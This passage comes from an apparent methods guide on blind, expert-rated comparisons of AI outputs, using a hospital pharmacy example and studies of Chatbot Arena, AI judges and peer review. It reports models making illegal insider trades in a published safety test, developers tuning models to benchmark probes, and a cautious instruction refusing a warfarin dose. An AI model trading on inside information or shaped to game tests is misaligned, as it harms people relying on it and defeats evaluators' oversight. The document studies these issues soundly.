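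Practitioners may well do better than these averages. In *Bot or not*, people who reported more expertise with AI guessed correctly more often, but those who reported more expertise in fiction did not. Loth and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.35) between accuracy and self-reported expertise in the subject. A hospital pharmacist who uses the model every day has both kinds of expertise. The pharmacist's task is also easier in some ways, because the two answers appear side by side, only one of them follows the instruction, and the contrast will be familiar after fifty pairs.

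The pharmacy can't edit out the hedges it is testing, so some clues will remain, and it has to find out how much the raters inferred from them.

### Asking raters to guess

The simplest check is to ask the raters which arm each answer came from. After the pharmacists have submitted all their verdicts, and before anyone opens the key, they should go through the pairs again and say whether A or B came from the instructed arm, or that they don't know. Asking during the scoring would tell them what to look for. Before this second pass, it also helps to ask them what they think the study was about, since their answers will show whether they had worked out the hypothesis.

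Trial researchers summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, named after the biostatistician Heejung Bang:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

"Don't know" counts in the denominator. The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose the first pharmacist guesses correctly for 50 pairs, wrongly for 30 and answers "don't know" for 20. The index is

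(50 − 30) / 100 = 0.20

The pharmacist would get the same result by recognising the arm in 20 pairs, guessing blindly in 60 others (30 right and 30 wrong) and giving no guess for the remaining 20. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.37. The pharmacist probably did better than chance, but 100 pairs are too few to tell whether the leak was slight or serious.

Different kinds of leak can also produce the same index. Twenty correct guesses and 80 "don't knows" would give 0.20 as well, probably because a few answers contained an obvious clue, such as a file name that someone forgot to remove. The organisers could then repeat the comparison without those pairs. With 60 correct guesses and 40 wrong ones, the index is again 0.20, but the likely cause is a faint clue in many of the answers, so there is no small group of pairs to remove.

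If raters score outputs one at a time, the organisers should calculate the index separately for each arm. If a rater believes that every output came from the instructed arm, the index will be 1 for that arm and −1 for the baseline arm. Pooling equal numbers of outputs from the two arms would give 0, the value for perfect blinding, and hide the rater's belief.

A negative index can also be informative. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report on the story study, gives separate results for the study's two guessing experiments. In the first, 424 people were right 39.93% of the time, and in the second, 481 people were right 51.97% of the time. If everyone had to name an author, these figures correspond to indices of about −0.20 and 0.04. The first group did worse than chance, so its members probably noticed a real difference between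 the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Readers who mistake AI stories for human ones may also give them the higher ratings that usually go with a human label, even though the researchers have told them nothing about who wrote the stories.

### Whether correct guesses mean biased scores

An index above zero is not enough to show bias, because raters may be guessing from quality. Suppose a pharmacist expects the instruction to help. They find no clue in the style of the answers, so they guess that whichever answer they preferred is the instructed one, and they say "don't know" when they saw no material difference. If their verdicts match the study's averages, they have 49 helped, 36 neutral and 15 harmed. Their guesses will then be right for the 49 pairs, wrong for the 15 and missing for the 36, and the index will be

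(49 − 15) / 100 = 0.34

This is higher than the first pharmacist's 0.20, although no knowledge of the arm influenced any verdict. For a rater who guesses this way, the index is the helped rate minus the harmed rate, so a more effective instruction makes the blinding look worse.

The neutral pairs help to separate the two explanations, because quality is little help in guessing the arm when the rater sees no clear difference. Suppose the first pharmacist called 36 pairs neutral. If they guessed the arm correctly for 18 of these, wrongly for 10 and didn't know for 8, the index would be 0.22, about the same as for the whole set, which would point to a leak through style. If they got 11 right and 11 wrong, the index would be 0, and their success elsewhere would probably come from their opinion of the answers. Raters' written reasons also help when they name a specific clue, such as "it sends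 the doctor to a specialist", rather than just "it is the better answer".

A rater who recognises which arm produced an answer may still judge it fairly. A pharmacist may recognise the source from the hedging but mark the answer down because a ward can't act on hedged advice, and would do the same if the words came from any other source. The rating is biased when the rater's belief about the source changes their judgement of the same words. Whether a preference for a style should count as "helped" is a separate question.

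The pharmacy could measure that effect by borrowing the design of *Bot or not*. It would show the same pairs to new pharmacists, tell them that one answer in each pair came from the new instruction, and assign that label at random. Suppose that believing an answer to be the instructed one raises its chance of being chosen by h percentage points. In the original study, correct guesses would have raised the instructed arm's share and wrong guesses would have lowered it. On average the two effects come to

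error in the helped rate = index × h

This formula has the same form as the one for position bias, with belief about the source replacing the side of the screen. If h is 10 points and the index is 0.20, the study overstates the helped rate by 2 points. If the pharmacists had recognised every instructed answer, it would overstate the rate by 10 points, and the true figure would be 39% instead of 49%. Even if all 10 points should have been "harmed" verdicts, the harmed rate would be only 25%. The helped rate would still be higher than the harmed rate, but a lead of only 2 or 3 points could disappear.

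The formula assumes that the label affects every rater in the same direction. If half the pharmacists favour the instruction and half resent it, h may average zero even though the label changes many individual verdicts. An index of zero can mislead for a similar reason. A pharmacist who is sure about 80 pairs, but right about only 40, has an index of zero, yet their beliefs may have influenced all 80 verdicts. The errors would roughly cancel in the helped rate but remain in the individual verdicts, and could make two pharmacists who agree about the advice appear to disagree.

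## Withholding model names and probes to prevent tuning to the test

Blinding keeps information from raters until they have finished scoring, whereas withholding keeps it from developers, prompt authors and the public, often for much longer. The purpose of withholding is to keep the test informative for later use. An organisation can do either without the other. The pharmacy could hide the arms from its pharmacists and then publish all 100 questions with the results, or it could reveal the arms to them and not publish anything.

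Withholding guards against *probe optimisation*, which means tuning a model, prompt or product to a test's particular probes instead of to the work they stand for. Suppose whoever wrote the pharmacy's instruction sees the questions and verdicts, notices several harmed verdicts on warfarin, and adds a line telling the model always to recommend a clotting test. The instruction will do better if the pharmacists compare the arms on the same 100 questions again, but no better when a ward asks about lithium. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, calls a benchmark overfitted when developers have optimised for it so heavily that performance on the more general task suffers.

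### The case for hiding names

An evaluator can withhold the probes, the names of the models, or both. The case for withholding names has four steps:

1. Tuning to a test takes a target to aim at and a reward for hitting it.
2. A published result that ties a named model to a known probe supplies both.
3. If the evaluator withholds the name, the developer gets no public credit for a good score and can't tell from the published results which weak answers came from its own model.
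4. Scores in the next round therefore stay closer to the models' real ability.

There is good evidence that public credit can motivate tuning. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operator, LMArena, later complained that Meta had not made it clear enough that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site.

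But a model can be trained on test questions even if nobody is after a reward. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and Findeis points out that they may pick up benchmark data inadvertently. If the pharmacy posts its 100 questions online, the questions can end up in the next model's training data whether or not the results table named the previous model.

### Behaviour near a published prompt

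The research group Aithos looked for effects of such exposure in a safety test. Scheurer and colleagues had published a prompt in November 2023 that gives a model the chance to trade shares on inside information. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* compares that prompt with 200 rewordings of the same scenario. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. Aithos gave each model each prompt 100 times and counted how often it made the illegal trade.

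Claude Sonnet 4 never traded. Qwen 3 traded in about 31% of runs on the published prompt and at similar rates on versions of about the same length, but it rarely traded on the much longer versions and almost never on the much shorter ones. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt, but it also refused nearly every time on the much shorter versions.

The published wording produced some of these models' worst behaviour, when it should have produced their best if the developers had tuned them to pass the test. Aithos suggests that exposure during training may have made the two models more sensitive to this scenario, but the study can't establish that. Claude Haiku 3 and several other models also misbehaved most near the published wording, and by Aithos' account some of the older models finished training before the prompt came out. Another explanation is that the wording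 was unusually good at provoking the trade from the start. Researchers who want to demonstrate a failure may try several wordings and keep one that works, in which case most paraphrases will be less effective. Aithos could separate the two explanations by writing a new prompt that provokes the trade equally well, keeping it private, and testing the same models on rewordings of it.

The study shows that a single wording can misrepresent a model's general behaviour, which is a reason to test several versions of each probe. It does not support hiding model names, since the prompt was public.

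### What developers can see anyway

Most organisations run a commercial model on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every probe. A pharmacy could insist on a contract that forbids the provider to keep its probes or train on them, but it would find compliance hard to check.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how much a provider can collect in this way, based on records of about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models. A company that serves its own model receives all the questions visitors put to that model, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it. Entering more models also brings in more questions. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

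Old questions are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. Questions that are merely similar may help too. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, identical except for the share of training examples that came from the Arena, and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena-style prompts:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU |
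|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena's operators object that an AI model judged these comparisons and that the 500 prompts never change, so the result doesn't show what the same training would achieve with live voters. MMLU is also a weak control, because a model that has learned to write more useful answers would not necessarily do better at multiple choice. Some of the improvement may therefore be real. Open-ended questions from another source would have been a better check.

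Withholding a model's name may not hide its identity. If the evaluator publishes sample answers, readers may recognise a model from its style. On sites where visitors write their own prompts, they can ask the model who made it, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) demonstrates.

### Anonymous entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names and see the scores privately, so a company could try several variants and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second.

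Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If N equally good variants have independent scores with a random error of standard deviation σ, the best score will on average exceed their true level by

excess = c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The same thing can happen in the pharmacy. Suppose the author of the instruction tries ten wordings that would all earn 49% helped verdicts in the long run, and one pharmacist scores 100 pairs for each. The standard error of each result is about 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will show about 57%. (The excess will be smaller if all ten face the same probes, since the luck of the draw then affects them alike.)

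Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company still benefits from the noise if it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

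The dispute is mostly about how large the advantage is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its detailed account. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. LMArena estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to a random error of about 5 points in each score. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in the site's later policy, the error would be about 1.7 times as large and the advantage about 19 points.

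LMArena also argues that the advantage fades once the model is public and new votes come in. If the operators pool old and new votes, the part that remains is roughly

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

so 3,000 new votes on top of 3,000 old ones would halve it. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. Some of what selection gains is also real, since variants do differ and LMArena sees helping companies find their best model as a good thing. The gain is real only as far as Arena voters want what other users want.

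The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few preferred companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they entered their private variants as part of the study.

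The site now calls itself Arena. Its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of the paper's recommendations:

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers receive scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model during testing; nobody can stop the test of a public model |
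| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no number stated |
| List all retired models | Public list |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments |

Arena also marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. For models listed before their public release, the provider must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. This would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let providers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction much like the pharmacy's, for a public model under test. The current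 version omits the sentence that allowed this.

Companies can still publish scores selectively, though fresh votes reduce what they can gain from it. Anonymity alone doesn't create the problem, because if Arena published all 27 scores under code numbers, readers would know how many attempts lay behind the best one and could allow for it.

### What outsiders lose

A hospital choosing between two models can't use a finding that "model C" gave better answers than "model F". Other researchers can't repeat the comparison, because they don't know which models to run. If the evaluator also hides the probes, everyone else has to trust that they were fair and that the evaluator didn't favour any model.

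Bansal and Maini explain why that trust could be misplaced. Scale AI runs a private leaderboard and also sells training data to model developers. Its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it evaluated. A company in this position has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its clients. Even if it chooses fairly, the experts who write its training examples may later judge the models and prefer answers that resemble their own.

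To see how large such a bias could be, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the experts of two imaginary companies. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies' answers to 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-4o preferred it in only 49.3%. On an Elo scale, the GPT-trained copy went from a 7-point lead to an 81-point deficit when Claude replaced GPT-4o as the judge.

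The result shows that the choice of evaluator can reverse a ranking, but not which evaluator was biased. Bansal and Maini report a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 queries between the judges, divided by different totals. Human experts may also behave differently from these model judges, and Bansal and Maini say they did not see the effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties and that separate organisations handle training and evaluation.

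### Other ways to protect a test

Keeping the probes private while naming the models avoids most of these losses. Buyers learn which model did well, and developers who want a higher score have to improve on the general kind of work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, to 40%, saying this was partly to prevent gaming. If a developer gained 10 points on every public test by tuning to it, the index would now rise by 6 points instead of 8. Going by machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's list, later editions of the same three tests still carry 40% of the weight in version 5.0 of the index.

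One of those tests, CritPt, keeps only its solutions private. A practitioner comparison has no solutions to hide, so the pharmacy would have to protect the questions. It most needs to keep them from whoever wrote the instruction, who could tune it to them in an afternoon. Hiding the model's name would achieve nothing here, because everyone in the hospital knows which model it uses.

Rotating the probes limits the damage from any leak, and the pharmacy could do this by drawing new questions from the ward log every year. The comparison within each round stays fair because both arms answer the same questions. Results from different years are harder to compare, since one year's questions may be easier than another's. Singh and colleagues show a related problem in a simulation of four models and two kinds of task. When the mix of tasks shifted halfway through and one model dropped out before the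 shift, the final ranking of all four changed. An evaluator who rotates probes therefore has to run the older models on the new questions too.

Keeping some old questions in each round helps detect tuning. Suppose half of next year's 100 questions are old, and a pharmacist judges that a revised instruction helped on 70% of the old questions but 50% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference is just under 10 points, so a 20-point gap would be reasonable evidence that the instruction's author had tuned it to the old questions, provided the new ones were not harder to improve on. With only 20 old questions among the 100, the standard error would be nearly 12 points and the same gap would be less convincing.

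A third party can repeat the work if the evaluator releases the probes after their last use. Delayed release lets outsiders find badly written questions, but only after people have acted on the results. It also ends the probes' usefulness, because any later model may have trained on them. Scheurer and colleagues included a canary string in their dataset, a marker that developers can search for when they filter training data. This works only if developers look for the marker and people who copy the prompt keep it. Instead of delaying release, OpenAI published some of the GDPval tasks and held back the rest.

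An evaluator can also show everything to an auditor and very little to the public. The auditor would need the probes, the model names, the key and a record of every attempt, including those the evaluator or developer abandoned. Public data can't always replace such an audit. Arena has opened its ranking code and some of its votes to inspection, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records corrections, such as one in May 2026 for voters' bias towards the answer on the left. But Arena's policy doesn't commit it to publishing the scores of variants that providers withdrew. An auditor could report how many were withdrawn without revealing any unreleased model, though an auditor who also sells services to the developers would have the conflict of interest that Bansal and Maini describe. In the pharmacy, a colleague from another department could keep the questions and a dated list of every wording the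 author tried.

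## Who counts as a domain practitioner, and what their judgement adds

A closed key and private probes protect a comparison from leaks and tuning, but they can't make up for raters who don't know the work. In the illustrative study, a ward pharmacist clearly counts as a practitioner. Pharmacists who work in another specialty, have retired or receive money from the model's developer are harder to classify.

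### Four properties that can come apart

Four things make someone a good rater: a formal qualification, current practice, experience with the kind of case being scored, and skill at judging other people's work. A qualification is the easiest to check, but it only shows that the person once met a minimum standard. Someone in current practice knows which guidelines apply today and what a ward can do on a Sunday. Someone with experience of similar cases has seen, for example, what happens when a patient on warfarin starts fluconazole. Someone skilled at judging can assess two competent answers fairly, even if they would never have written one of them themselves.

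Studies often assume this last skill without testing it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used trained writers as expert readers partly because they thought good writers were likely to be good readers too. Salinas and colleagues tested a similar assumption with law professors who both wrote answers and judged them. Professors whose own answers won more often were not significantly better at recognising a colleague's strong answer. With sixteen professors, the study could have missed a modest link, but the result is a reason to test judging skill directly.

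The table shows how five possible raters for the illustrative warfarin question compare.

| Possible rater | Qualified | In practice | Sees such cases | Judges others' work well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist in an anticoagulation clinic | Yes | Yes | Often | Unknown |
| Pharmacist on a children's cancer ward | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Unknown |
| Pharmacist who retired five years ago | Yes | No | Used to | Unknown |
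| Pharmacology professor who has never worked on a ward | Perhaps | No | No | Probably, from marking |
| Clinic pharmacist whom the developer pays | Yes | Yes | Often | Unknown |

The cancer pharmacist would spot a tenfold dosing error, but may not know how soon to repeat the clotting test. The organisers can let such raters skip questions outside their field. The retired pharmacist's knowledge goes out of date faster in some subjects than in others, and they may not notice which parts have changed. They could still judge whether an answer is clear, or whether it deals with an interaction doctors have known about for decades.

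Whether a professor counts as a domain practitioner depends on what the output is for. Salinas and colleagues asked law professors which answer a student should receive. Answering students is part of a law professor's job, so the raters were practitioners for that task. The same professors might be poor judges of a contract drafted for a client.

The pharmacist on the developer's payroll may have all four properties and still be a bad choice if they have a stake in the result, such as the hope of more work from the developer if its model does well. Payment alone isn't a problem, since most studies pay their experts. The organisers should disclose any such stake and check whether these raters' verdicts differ from those of raters without one.

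### How Mercor chose its experts

*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI projects, screened its experts. The index, known as APEX, tests models on the work of investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. Mercor looked for people with long professional experience and gave priority to those who had already labelled data for AI projects. It interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the strongest to take a one- to two-hour test in which they wrote prompts and rubrics. It hired those who passed, kept checking their work and removed people who underperformed. The extended version of the index drew on 137 experts, up from 76, with an average of more than seven years in their industries.

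This screening covers more than a licence does, but it selects for people who can spell out a standard in advance, because APEX's experts write the tasks and rubrics and an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does the grading. A pharmacy that wants people to choose between finished answers would have to test how well they do that instead.

In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) required candidates to pass separate checks on their knowledge of the field and on annotation skills, such as attention to detail and coping with ambiguity. The 38 participants averaged 5.24 years of experience after their last degree. Even so, reviewers marked 41.4% of these experts' rubric criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

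Screening can also remove legitimate disagreement. Suppose 100 pharmacists apply to be raters, of whom 60 value caution most and 40 value brevity most. The organisers, who also favour caution, write a test that 90% of the first group pass but only 45% of the second. The panel will consist of 54 pharmacists who favour caution and 18 who favour brevity, so the cautious share rises from 60% to 75%. The raters will also agree with each other more often, which will look like a sign of quality. The test should therefore use only pairs of answers on which competent pharmacists could not reasonably differ, such as an answer with a tenfold dosing error and the same answer without it.

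### Trained writers and lay readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared practitioners' judgements of the same texts with the public's. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave the same instructions and sample passages to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. In a second round, they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

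The writers then compared pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers without special training in writing also judged the pairs blind. Everyone had to choose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style, and explain each choice in two or three sentences. Three writers and about twenty lay readers judged each pair.

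The study reports most of its results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the preferences behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, they choose the human passage with probability 1 − p, so the ratio of the two passages' odds is

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Before fine-tuning, the writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of this size as six- to eightfold preferences for human work. But the odds of a writer picking the AI passage are the square root of that ratio, about 0.36. This means the writers picked the AI passage roughly 27% of the time, and the human one a little under three times as often. The table's figures for prompting alone come from this conversion and are approximate.

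| Share who chose the AI passage | Writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting alone | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Style, prompting alone | 29% | 51% |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, lay readers judged the AI passages to be better written, while writers judged them to be worse. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though lay readers did by a wider margin.

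The writers seem to have noticed specific signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting alone and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first round, the higher a passage's AI score from Pangram, the less likely the writers were to choose it. Lay readers' choices were much less sensitive to the score. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the score and the writers' choices, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning.

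Most of the link therefore has some other cause. The writers may have reacted to other faults that the study didn't measure, or they may have recognised machine prose and marked it down for that reason. They had a motive to do so, since cheap imitations threaten their income and the rival passages came from their peers. After the AI was fine-tuned, the writers favoured its passages. This counts against simple loyalty, but they may no longer have known which passages were the AI's.

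The writers also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did. Their kappa for quality was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for the lay readers. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Writing programmes probably teach a shared taste, and whether that taste is the right standard depends on the decision being made. An editor deciding whether a manuscript is ready has good reason to listen to the writers, while a publisher forecasting sales has more reason to listen to lay readers, because they buy the books.

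### Specialists and AI judges

Laypeople would be little help in judging a technical report, so researchers often use AI judges instead. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper at an ICLR 2026 workshop, tested whether AI judges and specialists find the same improvements. It compared a single baseline prompt with a set of structured prompts that tell a model to identify unstated assumptions, look for what is missing, find patterns and argue against itself. Both approaches produced analyses of a total of 758 documents in machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

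AI judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured version 15.6% to 32.0% higher, and judges from two other model families also favoured it. When AI judges picked the better analysis without scoring criteria, they chose the structured version 96.2% of the time. Of four blinded specialists, two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one found no meaningful difference.

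The split had much to do with unstated assumptions. The AI judges gave the structured version its biggest advantage for surfacing them, but the specialists who preferred the baseline thought the structured version was stating what everyone in the field already knew. A reader needs to know the field to tell whether a point is insightful or obvious.

That same knowledge can mislead a practitioner who rates on someone else's behalf. Stating an assumption that every hand surgeon shares teaches a hand surgeon nothing, but it might help a trainee. The second pharmacist may have made this mistake on the warfarin question by assuming that any ward would order the clotting test, when the junior doctor asking might be the one who forgets. The organisers should tell raters whom the answer is for, and could ask a few junior doctors to score the same pairs.

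Four specialists are too few to tell us much about which version most specialists prefer. Three of them had a preference, and one of those three chose the structured version. If 60% of all such specialists preferred it, a panel of three would still include at most one supporter about 35% of the time. If 96% preferred it, in line with the AI judges' choices, that would happen only about once in 200 panels. The study is therefore decent evidence that specialists don't favour the structured version as overwhelmingly as the AI judges do.

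AI judges have been more one-sided than people in other studies too. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), they preferred stories by a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) in 98.3% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.0% for human readers. All five AI judges leaned the same way, but three ran on the same underlying model, so their agreement adds little evidence. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) had two cybersecurity experts and two AI models score 71 short explanations. The two models' ratings agreed more closely than the experts' did, and the experts gave different reasons even when they gave the same rating.

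On the contract questions, though, Salinas and colleagues found that an AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, matched the majority of professors about as reliably as the professor who agreed with that majority most. Short answers to first-year law questions may suit an AI judge better than a long analysis meant for specialists. GDPval's automated grader also came close to its experts, but such results hold only for the kinds of work tested.

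### Former editors and peer reviews

Experts and an AI judge reached the same conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, a Harvard working paper by King and Worthington (2026). King and Worthington run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review draft papers before their authors send them to a journal. The study covered 124 drafts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed each draft, and GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged whether the human or the AI review was better.

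EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, and that in the other two its choice changed with the order of the reviews. Three former editors of scholarly journals each judged ten random pairs without knowing the source of either review, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases (87%).

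Editors are a sensible choice of judge because weighing reviews is part of their job, but these three had not read the drafts. They could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but not whether its criticisms were correct, and subject knowledge should matter most for judging correctness. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, argues that the comparison therefore tested the form of the reviews instead of their scholarship. He adds that a good human reviewer finds the few points that matter instead of listing every flaw. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive, which probably suits a model because it doesn't get tired.

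King and Worthington addressed part of this objection by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, to see whether style explained GPT-5.5's preference, and by checking claims in the reviews against the drafts. EconoTimes reports that the check found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and in 152 of 956 assessments of human ones (15.9%), with the AI working without web access. The AI's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from polish. But a low error rate doesn't show that the AI's points were the important ones, because accurate points can be trivial.

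In another study of peer review, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), 45 scientists judged every point in AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals for correctness, significance and evidence. That takes far longer than choosing between two whole reviews, but it requires knowledge that only someone in the field has.

The Harvard study's result went against the researchers' interests. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*) that he and Worthington had expected to find a good case for human reviewing, and so for rapidPeer, which will now have to change what it does. This makes bias towards the AI less likely, but the missing drafts are still a problem.

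### How few people stand behind a percentage

The Harvard editors' 87% comes from three people, and the specialists' split comes from four. Even in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers made only 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements, and the fine-tuning result rests on 30 AI passages, each used in three pairs.

More judgements from the same people help less than it seems, because each person brings the same habits to every pair. Suppose each of R raters judges m different pairs, p is the average rate at which raters choose the AI, and individual raters' long-run rates vary around p with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the result is then

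√( τ²/R + (p(1 − p) − τ²) / (R × m) )

Only the second term shrinks as each rater judges more pairs. With p at 87% and an assumed τ of 10 percentage points, three editors judging ten pairs each give a standard error of about 8 points. If the same three editors judged 100 pairs each, the standard error would fall to about 6 points. Thirty editors judging one pair each would also bring it to about 6, with 30 judgements instead of 300.

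The illustrative pharmacy has two raters. If pharmacists' long-run helped rates also vary by 10 points, choosing these two adds an error of about 7 points to the 49%, no matter how many questions they score. The pharmacy would gain more from asking ten colleagues to score 20 pairs each than from giving the same two raters another hundred pairs.

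## What helped, neutral and harmed assert

Ten raters would give the pharmacy a steadier helped rate than two, but the director would still need to know what "helped" means. In the illustrative study, "15% harmed" means that in 15% of verdicts, a pharmacist thought the answer written under the instruction was worse than the other one by enough to matter. Readers can easily mistake this for 15 in 100 patients coming to harm.

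"Helped, neutral, harmed" is not an established scale, so a study that uses it has to define the terms. *blind testing your chatbot arena style*, a post by the web agency Liip, describes blind comparisons of chatbot settings that use a similar scale of good, neutral and bad. Unlike "good" and "bad", which can describe one answer on its own, "helped" and "harmed" always describe a change from something else.

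### Baseline, purpose, user and threshold

A verdict depends on a baseline, a purpose, a user and a threshold. Let u be how well an answer serves a given user for a given purpose, in the rater's opinion. The difference between the arms is d = u(instructed) − u(baseline). If t is the smallest difference that matters, the verdicts are

helped: d > t
neutral: −t ≤ d ≤ t
harmed: d < −t

Changing any of the four can change the verdict even if the instructed answer stays the same, word for word.

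The contracts study by Salinas and colleagues shows how much the baseline matters. The weakest professor won 2.96% of comparisons against the two AI systems, and the strongest won 51.15%. The same AI answers were therefore much better than one professor's work and about as good as another's.

A baseline can also be unrealistic. AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can now load "skills", which are files of written procedures, sometimes with scripts, for a type of task. A skill is like the pharmacy's instruction, but longer. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence for skills comes from tests in which someone hand-picked the right skill and the agent had no memory of earlier work. In ordinary use the agent chooses from whatever skills it has and often does have such memory, so the measured benefit may not carry over. If the hospital's model already has a line telling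 it to recommend clotting tests, the pharmacy's baseline should include it.

Whether an answer that is safer but less useful counts as helped or harmed depends on the purpose. Suppose the instructed answer refuses to suggest a warfarin dose and sends the doctor to a clinic that opens on Monday, while the baseline answer gives a reasonable dose and says when to test. The instruction harmed if the purpose is to get a patient through Saturday night, but it helped if the hospital wants to stop junior doctors from adjusting warfarin alone. Pharmacists who haven't been told the purpose will each assume one, and the results will mix answers to two different questions.

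A warning that helps a novice and wastes a specialist's time raises the same problem for the user. Suppose a share q of the people asking are novices, the warning is worth g to each of them, and it costs each specialist c. The average effect is

q × g − (1 − q) × c

which is positive when q is greater than c / (g + c). If the warning saves a novice 20 minutes and costs a specialist one, it pays off on average as soon as about 5% of the askers are novices. The specialists' "harmed" verdicts are still correct for specialists, though, and the pharmacy may do better with a version that gives the warning only to people who need it. The cost could also grow over time, because people who see many needless warnings may stop reading them. The results should therefore report verdicts separately for each kind of user.

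Raters' thresholds also differ, but a concrete anchor can bring them closer. The pharmacy could define a material difference as one that would make the pharmacist phone the ward if the worse answer had gone out.

### Worse than the baseline, or dangerous

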